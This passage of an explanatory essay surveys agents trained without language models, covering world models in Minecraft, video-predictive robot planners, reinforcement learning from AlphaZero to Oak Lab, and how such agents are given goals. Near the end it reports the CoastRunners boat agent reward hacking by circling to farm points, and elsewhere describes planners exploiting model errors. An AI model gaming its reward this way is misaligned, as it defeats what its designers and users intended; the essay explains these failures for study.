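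The discount γ is 0.997, which halves the weight of a reward for every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for practically nothing, so the agent depends heavily on having the job split into short tasks. Training makes an action more likely if the return from that step is higher than the value function estimated, and less likely if it is lower. As in VPT, a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the version trained to copy people.

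Experienced human players take 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with VPT's best imitation-only agent and with three other agents trained to imitate the contractors' recordings. They gave each agent 1,000 hour-long attempts, each starting in a new world with no items. A fixed list of tasks guided Dreamer 4 from the first log to the diamond, and the three other agents received the same list. One of the three started from random weights and another from Dreamer 4's world model. The third was a vision-language-action model that started from Gemma 3, a Google model that reads text and images.

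| Item obtained | VPT, imitation only | Copying from random weights | Copying from Gemma 3 | Copying from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
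| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond in Minecraft without practising in the game, though it succeeded in only seven of its 1,000 attempts. VPT's reinforcement-learning agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute attempts, but only after the equivalent of more than 20 years of practice in the game.

The comparison with VPT's imitation-only agent overstates the world model's advantage. VPT trained on 70,000 hours of filtered video, about 28 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they count all 270,000 hours that OpenAI found before filtering. Much of the improvement also came from better imitation. When Hafner's team trained an agent by plain behaviour cloning on the contractors' recordings, without any task list, it made a crafting table in 63.8% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for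 VPT.

Comparing agents that copied the same recordings better shows what the world model contributed. Starting from the world model instead of random weights raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practice inside the world model raised it to 29.0%. Practice also cut the average time to get an iron pickaxe in successful attempts from 17 minutes to 13.

The world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3 at every stage before the diamond, although Gemma 3's pretraining had used far more data and computing power. This is one of the few tests in which an agent with a language-trained core and one without it learned from the same demonstrations. It doesn't show whether video or language is better in general, because the world model had already trained on thousands of hours of Minecraft, while Gemma 3 had to adapt to the game during the copying stage. A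 fairer test would first train Gemma 3 on the same video. Language pretraining did help, since the agent built on Gemma 3 made iron pickaxes almost 20 times as often as the one that started from random weights.

Dreamer 4's world model needed few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only some of the hours. They measured how closely the predicted frames matched what happened, on a scale from 0% for a model with no actions to 100% for a model with all of them. Ten hours of actions gave 53% on one measure of picture similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, roughly what VPT's labeller needed, the scores were 85% and 100%. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still scored 76% and 80% in the game's two other realms, which look very different and appeared in training only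 as video without actions. These tests measured only the predictions, so they don't show whether an agent that practised in such a model would still reach iron or diamonds.

Dreamer 4 uses almost no language. It receives its tasks as numbers, it predicts compressed frames, and the only words in its training data are those that appear on the game's screen. But the researchers chose the 20 tasks and put them in order, which supplied knowledge that players might read in a guide, such as the fact that a furnace comes before an iron pickaxe.

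### Planning towards a picture

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts abstract summaries instead of pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun, applied it to more than a million hours of internet video.

The encoder turns each small block of a video clip into a list of numbers called features. During training, the developers hide some of the blocks, and a second network, the predictor, estimates their features from the visible blocks. Training minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target features. Here E is the encoder, P is the predictor, x is the clip with blocks hidden, Δ marks the hidden blocks, and Ē(y) gives the target features, computed from the complete clip y.

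The encoder could satisfy this objective by giving every block the same features, which would make the predictor always right but the features useless. To prevent this, the target features come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the encoder's past weights, and training never adjusts Ē directly to make the targets easier to predict. The encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable, as long as it keeps what is predictable, such as the path of a thrown ball.

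V-JEPA 2 learned without text, captions or actions. To add actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. They kept the failed attempts and gave the network no information about what each operator was trying to do. The predictor receives the features of the recent frames, the position of the arm, and a proposed change in its position, angle and grip. It predicts the features of the next frame.

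Someone gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system computes the photograph's features and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result has the most similar features. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws new candidates near those, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then carries out the first action in the best plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. The system has no reward and no policy, so changing the photograph is enough to change what the robot does.

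Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. They compared it with Octo, which they class as a vision-language-action model. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings, then on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours came. It also received photographs as goals, and succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. These numbers are rough, because each combines ten trials from each laboratory. V-JEPA 2-AC even had a higher success rate at moving the cup than at grasping it (65%), although moving it requires grasping it.

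They also ran the search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had adapted to predict the results of robot actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never moved the cup or the box successfully. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels is wasteful. However, Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many candidates, which may partly explain its failures. Even V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action is too slow for catching a ball or working beside people.

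To help the robot with these jobs, the researchers supplied three photographs for each one, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched between them on a fixed timetable. The robot needed this help because planning further ahead is hard for two reasons. First, errors build up, since each prediction starts from the previous one. If every step adds an error of 1 millimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 16 millimetres after ten steps and more than a metre after 50. Second, the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only ten choices at each step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps.

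Planning toward a photograph of the end result can also fail. To move a cup to a shelf, the arm first has to travel away from the shelf to reach the cup, which makes the scene look less like the photograph. A planner that accepts only steps that make the scene look more like the photograph will never start the task.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second world model that predicts over longer time steps. It compresses a stretch of movement into four numbers, plans with those, and passes its first predicted stage to the ordinary model as a target. Given one photograph of the end result, the two-level planner moved the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%, while V-JEPA 2-AC alone scored zero on both. π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model given typed instructions instead of photographs, did about as well on the cup (68%) but worse on the box (36%). The planner's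 world models had trained on about 130 hours of robot video, roughly one seventy-seventh as much data as the π models. Each score comes from five repeats of the same ten set-ups, and the repeats mostly ended the same way.

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also co-written by LeCun, goes further in separating where to go from how to get there. The high-level model in its system, ID-WM, takes the current state and a list of random numbers as input, but no action, and produces a state the agent could reach within 25 steps. Different random numbers give different reachable states, so the planner searches over the numbers for a chain of five states that ends near the goal. A low-level world model then finds the actions that lead from each state to the next.

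ID-WM was tested in simulation, mostly on pushing a T-shaped block into a given position. With random starting points and goals, and exact positions as input, it succeeded in 77% of attempts, compared with 21% for a single-level planner and 20% for the earlier two-level planner. With images as input, ID-WM succeeded in 26% of attempts, the earlier two-level planner in 2%, and the single-level planner in none.

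ID-WM's lead over the earlier two-level planner may depend on the set-up. For goals 75 steps away, again from images, Zhou and colleagues measured 50% for ID-WM and 14% for the earlier planner. But *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the paper on the earlier planner, reports 61% for it on the same task at that distance. In both papers, single-level planning does much worse as the goal gets further away.

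V-JEPA 2-AC uses the least language of the robot controllers described here. It takes photographs as goals, plans by searching through features, and outputs arm movements. The only writing in its training data is text that happened to be filmed. Assran and colleagues list the reliance on photographs as a limitation and suggest connecting such models to language models so that people can state goals in words.

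### Robots that predict and act together

Most general-purpose robot controllers have been vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a typed instruction into motor commands. They start from a network trained on text and images, which has learned the names and appearance of many objects but much less about how a drawer slides or a towel folds. Most of what they learn about movement therefore has to come from robot recordings.

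A world action model starts with a video generator, which has already learned how scenes change. Its developers extend the generator to produce the robot's actions along with the future frames. The model also learns more from each robot recording, because it trains on every frame as well as on the actions. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) lists the gains developers have reported: less need for robot data, better tolerance of changed scenes, and some transfer to new tasks and new robot bodies.

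In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stanford for comparing designs of world action models. Earlier models differed in so many ways at once that nobody could tell which choices mattered. The team began with Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion weights, and trained it on 14,640 hours of video of robots and people handling things. This took two weeks on 32 high-end graphics processors and required no action labels. They then attached a second network, with 2 billion weights, to produce actions. The two networks exchange information as they run. The system can predict the video first and then choose matching actions, choose the actions first, or generate both at once.

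Training on robot video and generating video in order, a chunk at a time, raised the system's success on a set of long simulated tasks from 68.4% to 97.8% when it predicted video first. Real two-armed robots running OpenWAM made toast and finished the last layer of a small Rubik's cube. Runway's *Praxis-1*, which has open weights, uses the same approach to control real robots, starting from the company's own video generator.

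OpenWAM also provides evidence of the problem that *AnyGoal* describes. Yu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the result of an action, then tested whether it could pick the right result from 16 possible outcomes with the same starting point. When trained only on successful demonstrations, it picked correctly 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Adding recordings of the robot taking other actions in the same situation raised its accuracy to 71.3%.

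The same data helped an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from a predicted video. On four tasks it hadn't trained on, the model succeeded 21.5% of the time after training on demonstrations alone and 84.0% with the extra recordings. These results suggest that a world model needs to learn not only from videos of people doing things well but also from videos of other outcomes, which are less common on the internet.

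World action models still use a good deal of language. Wan2.2 makes videos from typed descriptions, so it learned from captioned video, and both of OpenWAM's networks take the typed instruction as input. These models count as agents built without language models because their core was never one, but what they learned about the world was shaped partly by what people write in captions. Their performance can also depend on the instruction. In another study, two world action models completed about 98% of tasks in a standard simulated test, but only 62% and 69% in a version with altered instructions.

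In that study, *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined whether the predicted videos are accurate enough to act on. A world action model combines prediction and control in one network, so a failure could come from either. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data, froze it, and used it to turn videos into actions, which a simulated robot carried out.

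When the researchers gave the inverse dynamics model real recordings of tasks it hadn't trained on, the robot succeeded in 57.0% of trials. Replaying the original recorded actions succeeded in 72.3%, so the model lost some accuracy but worked. The researchers then replaced the recordings with videos that Wan2.2 and Cosmos had predicted for the same tasks, after training both on other tasks in the same simulator. Success fell to 0.3% with Wan2.2 and 0.4% with Cosmos. Even when a task counted as solved if any of 50 predicted videos worked, the rates were 4.6% and 5.9%.

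The videos looked plausible overall, but their faults were concentrated around the gripper, which looked flat, had its fingers in impossible positions, or touched things that weren't in the scene. A gripper takes up a small part of the picture, so a generator that learns to get the average pixel right uses most of its capacity on the table and the wall behind it. LeCun warned about this waste, and it affects the part of the picture that determines whether the robot picks anything up.

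Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by passing each predicted frame through the frozen inverse dynamics model during training and adding a penalty when the action it recovered differed from the real one. Success on new tasks rose to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos, close to the 57.0% for real recordings. Since the same inverse dynamics model was used to both train and evaluate the generators, they might have learned to produce frames that suit that particular model. But the penalty also helped LingBot-VA, a complete world action model that chooses its own actions. Its success rate rose from 35.1% to 47.2% in a test that changed the lighting, background, camera position and other features of familiar tasks.

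Those figures are still low. Without the penalty, LingBot-VA completed 98.5% of the same kinds of task when the scene looked as it had in training, but only 9.5% when the camera had moved. A robot this sensitive to camera position is a long way from working in places it has never seen.

Predicting video also slows the robot down, because frames contain far more tokens than actions do. Some developers avoid the delay by predicting frames only during training. FastWAM, a model trained this way, also benefited from Zhao and colleagues' penalty, which suggests that much of the value of predicting the future comes from what the network learns by doing it.

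### Where the predictions fail

The most direct way to find the faults in a world model is to let a person play in it. Hafner and colleagues gave a player 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, inside three simulations of Minecraft that neural networks had learned. The player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4's world model, five in a model called Oasis and none in one called Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model would fill in a large structure that the player hadn't built. It was predicting what players usually do next, which is place more blocks, instead of predicting the effect of each click.

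Even the best world models have short memories. Dreamer 4's uses the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the others the team compared use at most 1.6. If a player turns away from a chest for ten seconds, the model's input no longer shows that the chest was there. Items in the player's inventory also blur or change into other items. Finding a diamond takes about 20 minutes, so the agent never practises the whole task in one imagined sequence.

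World models that cover a wider range of scenes have tended to be less accurate. Genie 3, an interactive world generator that DeepMind announced in 2025, can produce a wide variety of scenes that people can move around in. But it accepts only camera movements and one all-purpose button, which rules out most of what a Minecraft player does. Hafner and colleagues judged that such generators still simulated the physics of objects too inaccurately to train capable agents.

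An agent can also learn to exploit its model's mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues call "wormholes". Suppose a model of a maze wrongly predicts, once in a thousand cases, that the agent will pass through a wall. A planner that compares thousands of routes will find that case and choose it because it looks like the shortest route. An agent that searches more thoroughly finds more of these errors.

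Both ID-WM and Dreamer 4 limit this by keeping the agent close to the training data. ID-WM penalises extreme values of the random numbers that its planner searches over, and Dreamer 4 penalises a policy that strays from human play. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on a representative sample of the recordings, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. These measures work, but they make the agent less likely to find actions that nobody has demonstrated, which is the reason for having a world model.

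All these agents plan over seconds or minutes, and their models cover tabletops, mazes and a video game. The strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes would require predictions about governments and companies over months. Planning at several levels is one way to predict further ahead, since a high-level model can skip the details, but even ID-WM's high-level model moves only 25 steps at a time. More video would not be enough either, because a recording of a board meeting shows people talking around a table, but what happens next depends on what they say.

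## Learning from reward without human examples

An agent can also learn without recordings of people, by acting and repeating whatever earned a reward. It tries an action, receives a reward (usually zero), corrects its estimate of how promising its situation was, and adjusts its policy to favour actions that turned out better than estimated. The agent needs the estimate because rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. For example, a chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20.

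Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, handles the delay by learning from the gap between one estimate and the next. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it updates its value function V:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, made a step later from the reward and the discounted value of the new state. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

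Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C in order and gets a reward of 1 on leaving C. Each room's estimated value starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first walk, C rises to 0.5, while A and B stay at 0 because each leads to a room whose estimate is still 0. On the second walk, B rises to 0.25 and C to 0.75. On the third walk, A rises for the first time, to 0.125, while B reaches 0.5 and C reaches 0.875. With more walks, all three approach their true value of 1.

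Training also uses this error to improve the policy. If room B also has a door to a dead end worth 0, going through it after the third walk gives an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and training makes the agent less likely to choose that door. The agent learns this without waiting to see how the walk ends. Dreamer 4 uses a related method inside its world model.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program that played against itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call its play superhuman, although Tesauro claimed only "master-level play" in the title of his 1994 paper.

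### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is still the clearest success of learning from reward alone. Its neural network looks at a board and produces a probability for each legal move, plus an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero explores 800 lines of play. At every position in a line, it picks the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

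Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search therefore favors moves that have worked well so far and moves with a high P that it has barely tried.

After the game, training pushes the network's probabilities towards the moves the search visited most, and its value estimate towards the final result. (AlphaZero waits for that result instead of using the temporal-difference update.) The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by copying the search, and the improved network then makes later searches better.

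DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of Google's specialised chips, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

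The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess helped it with Go. AlphaZero also relied on a perfect simulator, which could compute the exact result of any move with very little computation.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, planned with a model it had learned and matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It still needed a simulator of the real rules for its practice games. Sutton told Sequoia that the field has no examples of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he half expected someone to produce a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. MuZero, which Silver worked on, is a counterexample to Sutton's original claim.

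Self-play can also leave weaknesses that nobody notices. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97% of their games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned its tactic of slowly surrounding a group of KataGo's stones and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo's self-play games had presumably included little of this tactic.

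### Adaptive Agent and its successors

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) is the best evidence that an agent trained on reward can handle tasks it has never seen. It trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose tasks combine landscapes, objects, goals and rules in more than 10⁴⁰ possible ways. For example, a rule might turn two objects into a third when they touch. The agent isn't shown some of the rules, so it has to experiment to work them out.

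The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers its earlier attempts. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so it adapts through memory alone, much as a language model adapts to what is in its context. On new tasks it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. DeepMind's training software helped by repeatedly choosing practice tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

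A new XLand task has the same physics, kinds of object and agent's body as the old ones. Mastering it is more like finishing a new level of a familiar game than learning a new game, let alone a job.

Later work has extended the approach, but only in simulation. In 2024, researchers at Oxford built Kinetix, a generator of 2D physics puzzles, and trained an agent on tens of millions of its random puzzles. The agent then solved some hand-made puzzles it had never seen, and learned harder ones faster than an agent trained from scratch. In 2025, a DeepMind team led by Junhyuk Oh had a computer search for the learning rule itself. The rule it found beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, and also did well in games not used in the search. But SIMA 2, DeepMind's 2025 agent for playing many commercial-style 3D games, has the company's Gemini language model at its core.

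### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

Suppose a task offers four options at each step and gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. A simulator running a million attempts a second would need about 13 days to produce one success. If the task required 30 correct choices, the simulator would need more than 36,000 years. Until the first success, every reward and every estimate is 0, so the temporal-difference error is also 0 and the agent learns nothing.

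If the agent has first learned from people and picks correctly 80% of the time, it gets 30 choices right about once in 800 attempts, which the same simulator can run in less than a thousandth of a second. Most real tasks have more than one solution, so the first calculation overstates the number of attempts needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the task. Needing far fewer attempts after learning from people is the advantage Patel pointed to, and it is why developers usually start with video or text.

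DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human play from recorded games, which already made it better than about 84% of ranked players. After reinforcement learning, it was better than 99.8% of them.

Developers can make rewards more frequent without human examples. Self-play is the most successful method, because one side wins every game that isn't drawn. Even two players who move at random reach checkmate in about 15% of chess games, so AlphaZero had something to learn from at the start. A developer can also reward partial progress. If the 20-step task gave a reward after every five correct choices, the agent would need about 1,000 attempts per stage, or 4,000 in total. However, someone has to know what the stages are. Other agents get extra reward for reaching situations they can't predict. This helps in mazes, but such an agent may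 also stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton want to bring this kind of learning back to the centre of AI. They argue that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience, after an era of simulation, which produced AlphaZero, and then an era of human data, which produced language models. An agent would learn from one continuous stream of events lasting years, instead of from separate conversations. It would act through software, instruments and machines as well as dialogue, and plan by predicting the consequences of its actions.

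Silver and Sutton's most distinctive proposal is to train agents on "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. Developers often train language models on the opinion of someone who judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton say this limits what the agent can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. Grounded rewards can still include human feedback if it follows the consequences, such as a report on how a cake tasted from someone who ate it, rather than an expert's guess based on the recipe.

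Silver and Sutton's recent examples don't support doing without human data altogether. One is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind built it on a pretrained language model, and it began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs before generating 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Another is DeepSeek's reasoning model, which also started as a language model. Both systems show that practice can take an agent well beyond the human examples it starts with. Silver and Sutton even allow that an agent might use a language model to choose or evaluate actions while it plans.

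Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on the more radical approach of using no human data. So far, it has announced only funding, computing and hires, and has published no experimental results. In June, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company would train its superlearners on Google's cloud. It added six "cofounders" in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. One of them, Oh, will run its reinforcement learning. He and two of the others worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much recordings of human games helped.

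### Oak Lab and the big world

Sutton left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab in July 2026. Oak Lab's reasoning starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They think this is obvious because the world contains other agents just as complex. On this view, an agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation, suited to the part of the world it has encountered, and has to keep changing as the agent moves on. Javed concludes that no single system could learn everything, and expects many minds that share a design but know different things.

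Oak Lab is less strict than Ineffable about human data. Javed told Sequoia that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the real disagreement is over freezing the weights afterwards. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. Javed thinks an agent should similarly be able to replace a skill that has stopped working.

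A network that updates on one new example at a time tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". Part of the proposed cure is to give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Another part is continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few little-used units with new random ones.

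Only continual backpropagation has a prominent published result. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn. In one version of the experiment, their accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Networks with continual backpropagation kept learning. This is an advance in keeping networks able to learn new things, but it doesn't address the separate problem of forgetting old ones.

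*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab plans to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton and Javed envision a network with a trillion weights. Javed concedes that running it on 20 watts is impossible today, because holding that many weights in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton answers that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a version that ran on 2,000 watts now would be enough. That assumes hardware keeps doubling in efficiency every 18 months. Javed also warns that performance will get worse before it gets better. This is a fair point about any new approach, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell early progress from failure.

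### Rewards, time and transfer

A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but it is much less clear how to score an agent for running a company or writing a history book. Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many measurements to use, including profit, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A second neural network could combine them into a reward that suits the user. If the user asked it to "improve my fitness", it might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mix if the user was dissatisfied. This design is sensible, but a typed request means that the system still relies on language to set the goal, even if the agent itself has never processed any text. The measurements can also be poor indicators of what the user wants.

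Real-world trials are also slow. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years. An agent could practise in a world model it had learned, and developers could copy a trained agent instead of training each new one from scratch. Silver and Sutton still accept that physical trials take time, and they consider this a possible safety benefit because it may slow down AI that improves itself. The delay would be much smaller for software, where a program can often test an idea in seconds.

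Simulators are the usual way to save time, and Sonya Huang of Sequoia pointed out that newer self-driving companies train mostly in them. Javed answered that engineers have to build each simulator and repair it whenever a real car behaves differently, so the engineers' speed limits the method. Sutton added that no simulator could capture what is going on in another person's mind. Javed and Sutton would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. The best results from reward alone, AlphaZero's and Adaptive Agent's, came from simulators that people had built, though Javed and Sutton may be right in the long run.

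It is also unclear whether skill at games carries over to anything else. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems. They think the gap is now easier to cross because agents can operate ordinary computers and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. Both advances came largely from language models, so they are better evidence for combining reinforcement learning with language models than for starting from scratch.

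Alfred Lin, also of Sequoia, raised a similar objection, that nobody learns to build a rocket purely by trial and error, because schools pass on thousands of years of knowledge. Javed agreed, and said that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture, from which it would learn as people do. Most of that knowledge is in writing, so such an agent would end up reading even if it had started without text.

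### OmegaStar

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 if computers suddenly became a trillion times faster. One answer was OmegaStar, an enlarged AlphaStar with a network the size of a human brain. It would play all 30,000 or so games in the online store Steam, with as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft, in the hope that it would learn general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones.

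AlphaStar took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Kokotajlo estimated that the larger network would need at most 10³⁰ to match it at StarCraft. At that rate, learning 30,000 games would take 3 × 10³⁴ operations, less than a third of the imaginary budget of 10³⁵.

In addition to learning from games, Kokotajlo's OmegaStar would learn language by predicting text, as language models do, and by talking to people. He proposed using some of the remaining budget to have it read the entire internet and predict the next word, hidden words, and missing parts of images and videos. He would also connect it to a chatbot that billions of people could talk to, and reward it for keeping them engaged.

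Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that at least one of his five designs would transform the world, and later lowered it to 80%. Both estimates cover all five designs, including an enormous language model, so they are weak evidence about OmegaStar alone. He described how OmegaStar would train but not why the result would be so capable. He later said he had left readers to draw that conclusion, partly for lack of space and partly because he was wary of publishing designs for AGI. The thought experiment does not establish whether 30,000 games would have been enough without the internet.

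## Giving such an agent a goal and checking what it pursues

Kokotajlo would have rewarded OmegaStar for keeping people engaged, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what anyone wants from an AI. People can at least write down what they want when an agent takes instructions in words. If it doesn't, its makers have to express the goal as a reward function, a task code, a demonstration clip or a picture of the outcome they want, and then check whether the agent is pursuing it.

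### Rewards, codes and clips

A reward function, the rule that sets an agent's reward, can use anything a program can measure, but training makes the agent pursue the reward itself, regardless of what it was meant to represent. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where the targets reappeared soon after it hit them, and it circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

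Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Transformer points out that it becomes much more serious when the "game" is managing a hospital or keeping a power grid running. OpenAI could have fixed the boat race by rewarding progress along the course, but only because someone watched the boat and noticed the problem.

A task code, like those Dreamer 4 receives, is simpler, but it has meaning only because the agent trained on that task. Dreamer 4 has codes for only twenty tasks, and a user can't combine the code for mining iron with a request to stay out of the village.

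Demonstration clips are more flexible. Researchers have trained Minecraft agents that watch a short recording of someone playing and then try to do the same thing in a new place. The clip shows the method as well as the result, but the agent has to guess which parts matter. If the player walks around a wheat field, they could be sparing the crop or taking a quicker path.

One way to give an agent a goal is to show it a picture of the wanted outcome, without specifying how to reach it. For a policy, this is a form of goal conditioning, which adds a description of the goal, g, to the policy's input, so that π(a | o) becomes π(a | o, g). The robot planners that search for actions leading to a photograph also use pictures as goals, but they have no policy. Training a policy to use pictures as goals is difficult because recordings of people rarely come with pictures of what they were trying to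 achieve.

### Pantograph's Minecraft model

Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced for robots in 2017, supplies the missing goals. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B. The attempt earns no reward, but it shows how to push a puck to B, so the developer changes the goal label from A to B and trains on the attempt as a success.

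Pantograph, a robotics company, applied this to video in July 2026. It takes a frame from a video and treats a later frame in the same video as the goal. An hour of video at 20 frames per second contains about 2.6 billion such pairs, none of which need labeling. The model learns very little from many of them, since a frame from a tenth of a second later looks almost the same. Alex, a co-founder, compared this on the forum Hacker News to predicting the next word, where many guesses are dull but enough are hard that the model still learns.

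From these pairs the model learns a value function, V(o, g), which is roughly the probability that goal frame g will appear in the player's future, given what the player sees now, o. This requires no record of which keys the player pressed. Pantograph lists several ways to learn it, including contrastive learning. In a simple version, a network is given two frames and estimates the probability D that the second followed the first. Half of the pairs it is trained on are real, and the other half use a frame picked at random. For a perfectly trained network, D/(1 − D) = p(g | o)/p(g). An output of 0.9 means that the goal frame is nine times as likely to follow this moment as to turn up in a random piece of video.

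The chance of reaching a goal also depends on the player's skill. An expert will probably get across a row of floating platforms where a beginner would probably fall. A value function normally applies to one policy, but internet video shows millions of players of all skill levels, so the company has the model estimate the player's skill from the preceding frames.

The model still has to learn to press keys, so Pantograph uses a smaller set of recordings that include the actions. The value function makes this stage much easier because it reduces a long plan to a choice of the next step. Suppose the goal is a picture of a village and the agent is standing at a fork. If players reach such a view 60% of the time after going left and 20% of the time after going right, the agent should go left. It doesn't need to work out the rest of the route, because the estimates already account for it.

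A value function can also correct for luck, which misleads an agent that only copies. Suppose 950 of 1,000 players open a chest that contains a diamond one time in ten, and the other 50 dig at a spot where they find one nine times in ten. The chest produces 95 diamonds and the digging produces 45. A policy that copies what players did before a diamond appeared would open the chest 68% of the time, although digging works nine times as often. A good value function would score the chest at 0.1 and the digging spot at 0.9.

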